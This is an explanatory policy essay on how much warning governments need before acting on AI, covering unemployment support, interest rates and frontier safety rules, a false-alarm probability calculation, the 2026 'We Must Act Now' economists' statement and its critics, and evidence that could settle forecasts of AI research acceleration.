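Governments face several decisions about AI, and they need much more warning for some than for others.

| Decision | Warning needed | If officials act too early | If they act too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment support | Weeks | They can stop payments but not recover most of the money | They can make back payments but not undo evictions |
| Interest rates | A year or more | They can reverse the rate but not the lost jobs or higher prices | The same |
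| Safety rules for frontier developers | Possibly more than a year | They can lift the rules but not recover the lost research time | They cannot recover a stolen model or undo a catastrophe |

Unemployment support can start after people lose their jobs, particularly if a law sets the trigger in advance, as Sahm proposed for recessions. But a trigger based on job losses could miss AI's early effects, because in the payroll records firms hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. In the United States, someone who has never held a job usually can't claim unemployment insurance, so faster detection wouldn't help them unless the law also changed who qualifies.

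The Federal Reserve can correct a mistaken interest rate within weeks, but a rate change may take a year or more to have its full effect. Mistakes about long-run growth also accumulate. If officials believe the economy can grow by 2% a year when it can grow by 3%, after four years they will underestimate its capacity by about 4%. They might then keep rates too high and put people out of work unnecessarily. The opposite mistake could cause inflation, as late recognition of the productivity slowdown may have done in the 1970s. Since both mistakes do harm, officials should not simply lean toward assuming an AI boom.

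Safety rules probably need the most warning because legislation is slow. New York's RAISE Act takes effect just over a year after the governor signed it, and at the pace METR reports, task length would grow more than tenfold in that time. Legislators could shorten r by passing a law now that gives an agency limited emergency powers and specifies the evidence it needs to use them. The agency would then have to make only the final decision quickly. Officials might use the powers on poor evidence or keep them too long, so the law would need an expiry date and review by a court or legislature.

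### The cost of a false alarm

If p is the probability that an alarm is correct, acting on it is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

where H is the net harm that action would prevent if the alarm were correct, and C is the cost of acting if it were false.

Suppose there is a 2% chance in any quarter that AI research begins to accelerate sharply. An indicator raises an alarm in 90% of the quarters in which this happens and 10% of those in which it doesn't. The probability that a given alarm is correct is

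(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 0.16

About five alarms in six would be false, even though the indicator seems accurate. Officials should then act only if H is more than about 5.4 times C. Asking a company for more data would easily pass this test because the request is a small burden, but halting the company's research might not pass.

Officials could also wait for a second alarm. If errors in different quarters are independent, two alarms in a row raise the probability to about 62%. But waiting takes another three months, during which a quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 78% and one that doubles every ten years grows by less than 2%. The 62% may also be too high, because the errors may not be independent. A changed survey question, for example, could cause several false alarms in a row.

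False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. This indicator would produce about two false alarms every five years, and a government that had restricted companies each time might ignore a correct third alarm. Excessive caution can also do direct harm. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

The formula gives little guidance about extreme risks. If H includes human extinction, H can be large enough to justify almost any action, including dangerous ones, even when extinction is very unlikely. Officials can reduce this problem by estimating how much an action would lower the risk, instead of counting the whole catastrophe as harm prevented. A pause by one company, for instance, might lower the risk only slightly if its rivals carried on.

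### The economists' call to prepare

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement arguing for preparation before the evidence is complete. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the organisers. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the resulting economic change could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of such AI and build institutions that steer it toward complementing people. Nearly 2,000 people had signed within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

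Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". The official figures might never provide that certainty. Khanna (2026) reports in *Now you see it, now you don't* that Michael Spence, one of the laureates who signed, thinks the transformation may barely show up in statistics.

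The signatories could sign the statement without agreeing on what AI will do. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists about AI's effect on the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a loss and three a gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The statement is therefore evidence of widespread concern but does not establish that a transition has begun.

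Its critics objected mainly that it does not recommend any particular policy. Smith (2026), in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, warned that once people agree that something must be done, politicians can present any measure as that something. Henderson made the same objection in *This is something*. The objection is strong because the case for acting early depends on what the action costs and whether a government can reverse it. Better data collection would be easy to defend on those terms, but a large tax or a ban would be much harder. The statement's call for research is more specific than its critics acknowledge, but its call for new "guardrails" could cover almost any policy.

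Karpf sees such letters as publicity that helps AI companies keep the public talking about the rapid pace of AI. *AI Experts Urge Governments to Prepare for Economic Disruption* (Chakraborty, 2026) lists senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and Korinek was on leave at Anthropic. But Daron Acemoglu, who is known for forecasting modest economic gains from AI, also signed, so commercial interest cannot explain all of the support.

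Basharzad (2026), in *We Need to Do Nothing About AI*, argues that fear of new technology is nothing new and that governments should leave AI alone. Earlier technologies are good evidence that economies can adapt over decades, but weaker evidence that they can adapt to a change that takes only a few years. The two sides dispute whether AI will change the economy that quickly.

### What would show that one side is wrong

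Kapoor and his co-authors have begun to test whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers leading agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If reviewers began to accept such papers, and the measured research speedup rose from 1.7 to 3 or more within a year, it would be hard to argue that AI research has bottlenecks that AI cannot soon remove. If hospitals, banks and other regulated organisations handed whole jobs to AI within a year or two of a model's release, that would be strong evidence against the researchers' broader claim that AI diffuses slowly.

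The case for rapid internal acceleration would be much weaker if models kept improving on checkable tasks while the research speedup stayed near 1.7 through 2027. That would suggest something else, such as judgement or computing power, was limiting progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. But Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests, and that developers find it harder to train AI for work that has no clear measure of success, such as choosing a research direction.

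Reaching the end of 2027 without a superhuman AI researcher would count against the November forecast only if companies had continued at full speed, because the forecast does not apply if they pause. Outsiders would also need figures from inside the companies, since public data could look the same in a slow year as during a well-hidden acceleration.

Each side could also be right about part of the question. A company might automate its research in 2027 while most businesses took another ten years to reorganise around the results. Existing statistics might then arrive soon enough for decisions about unemployment support but much too late for decisions about the company's safety.
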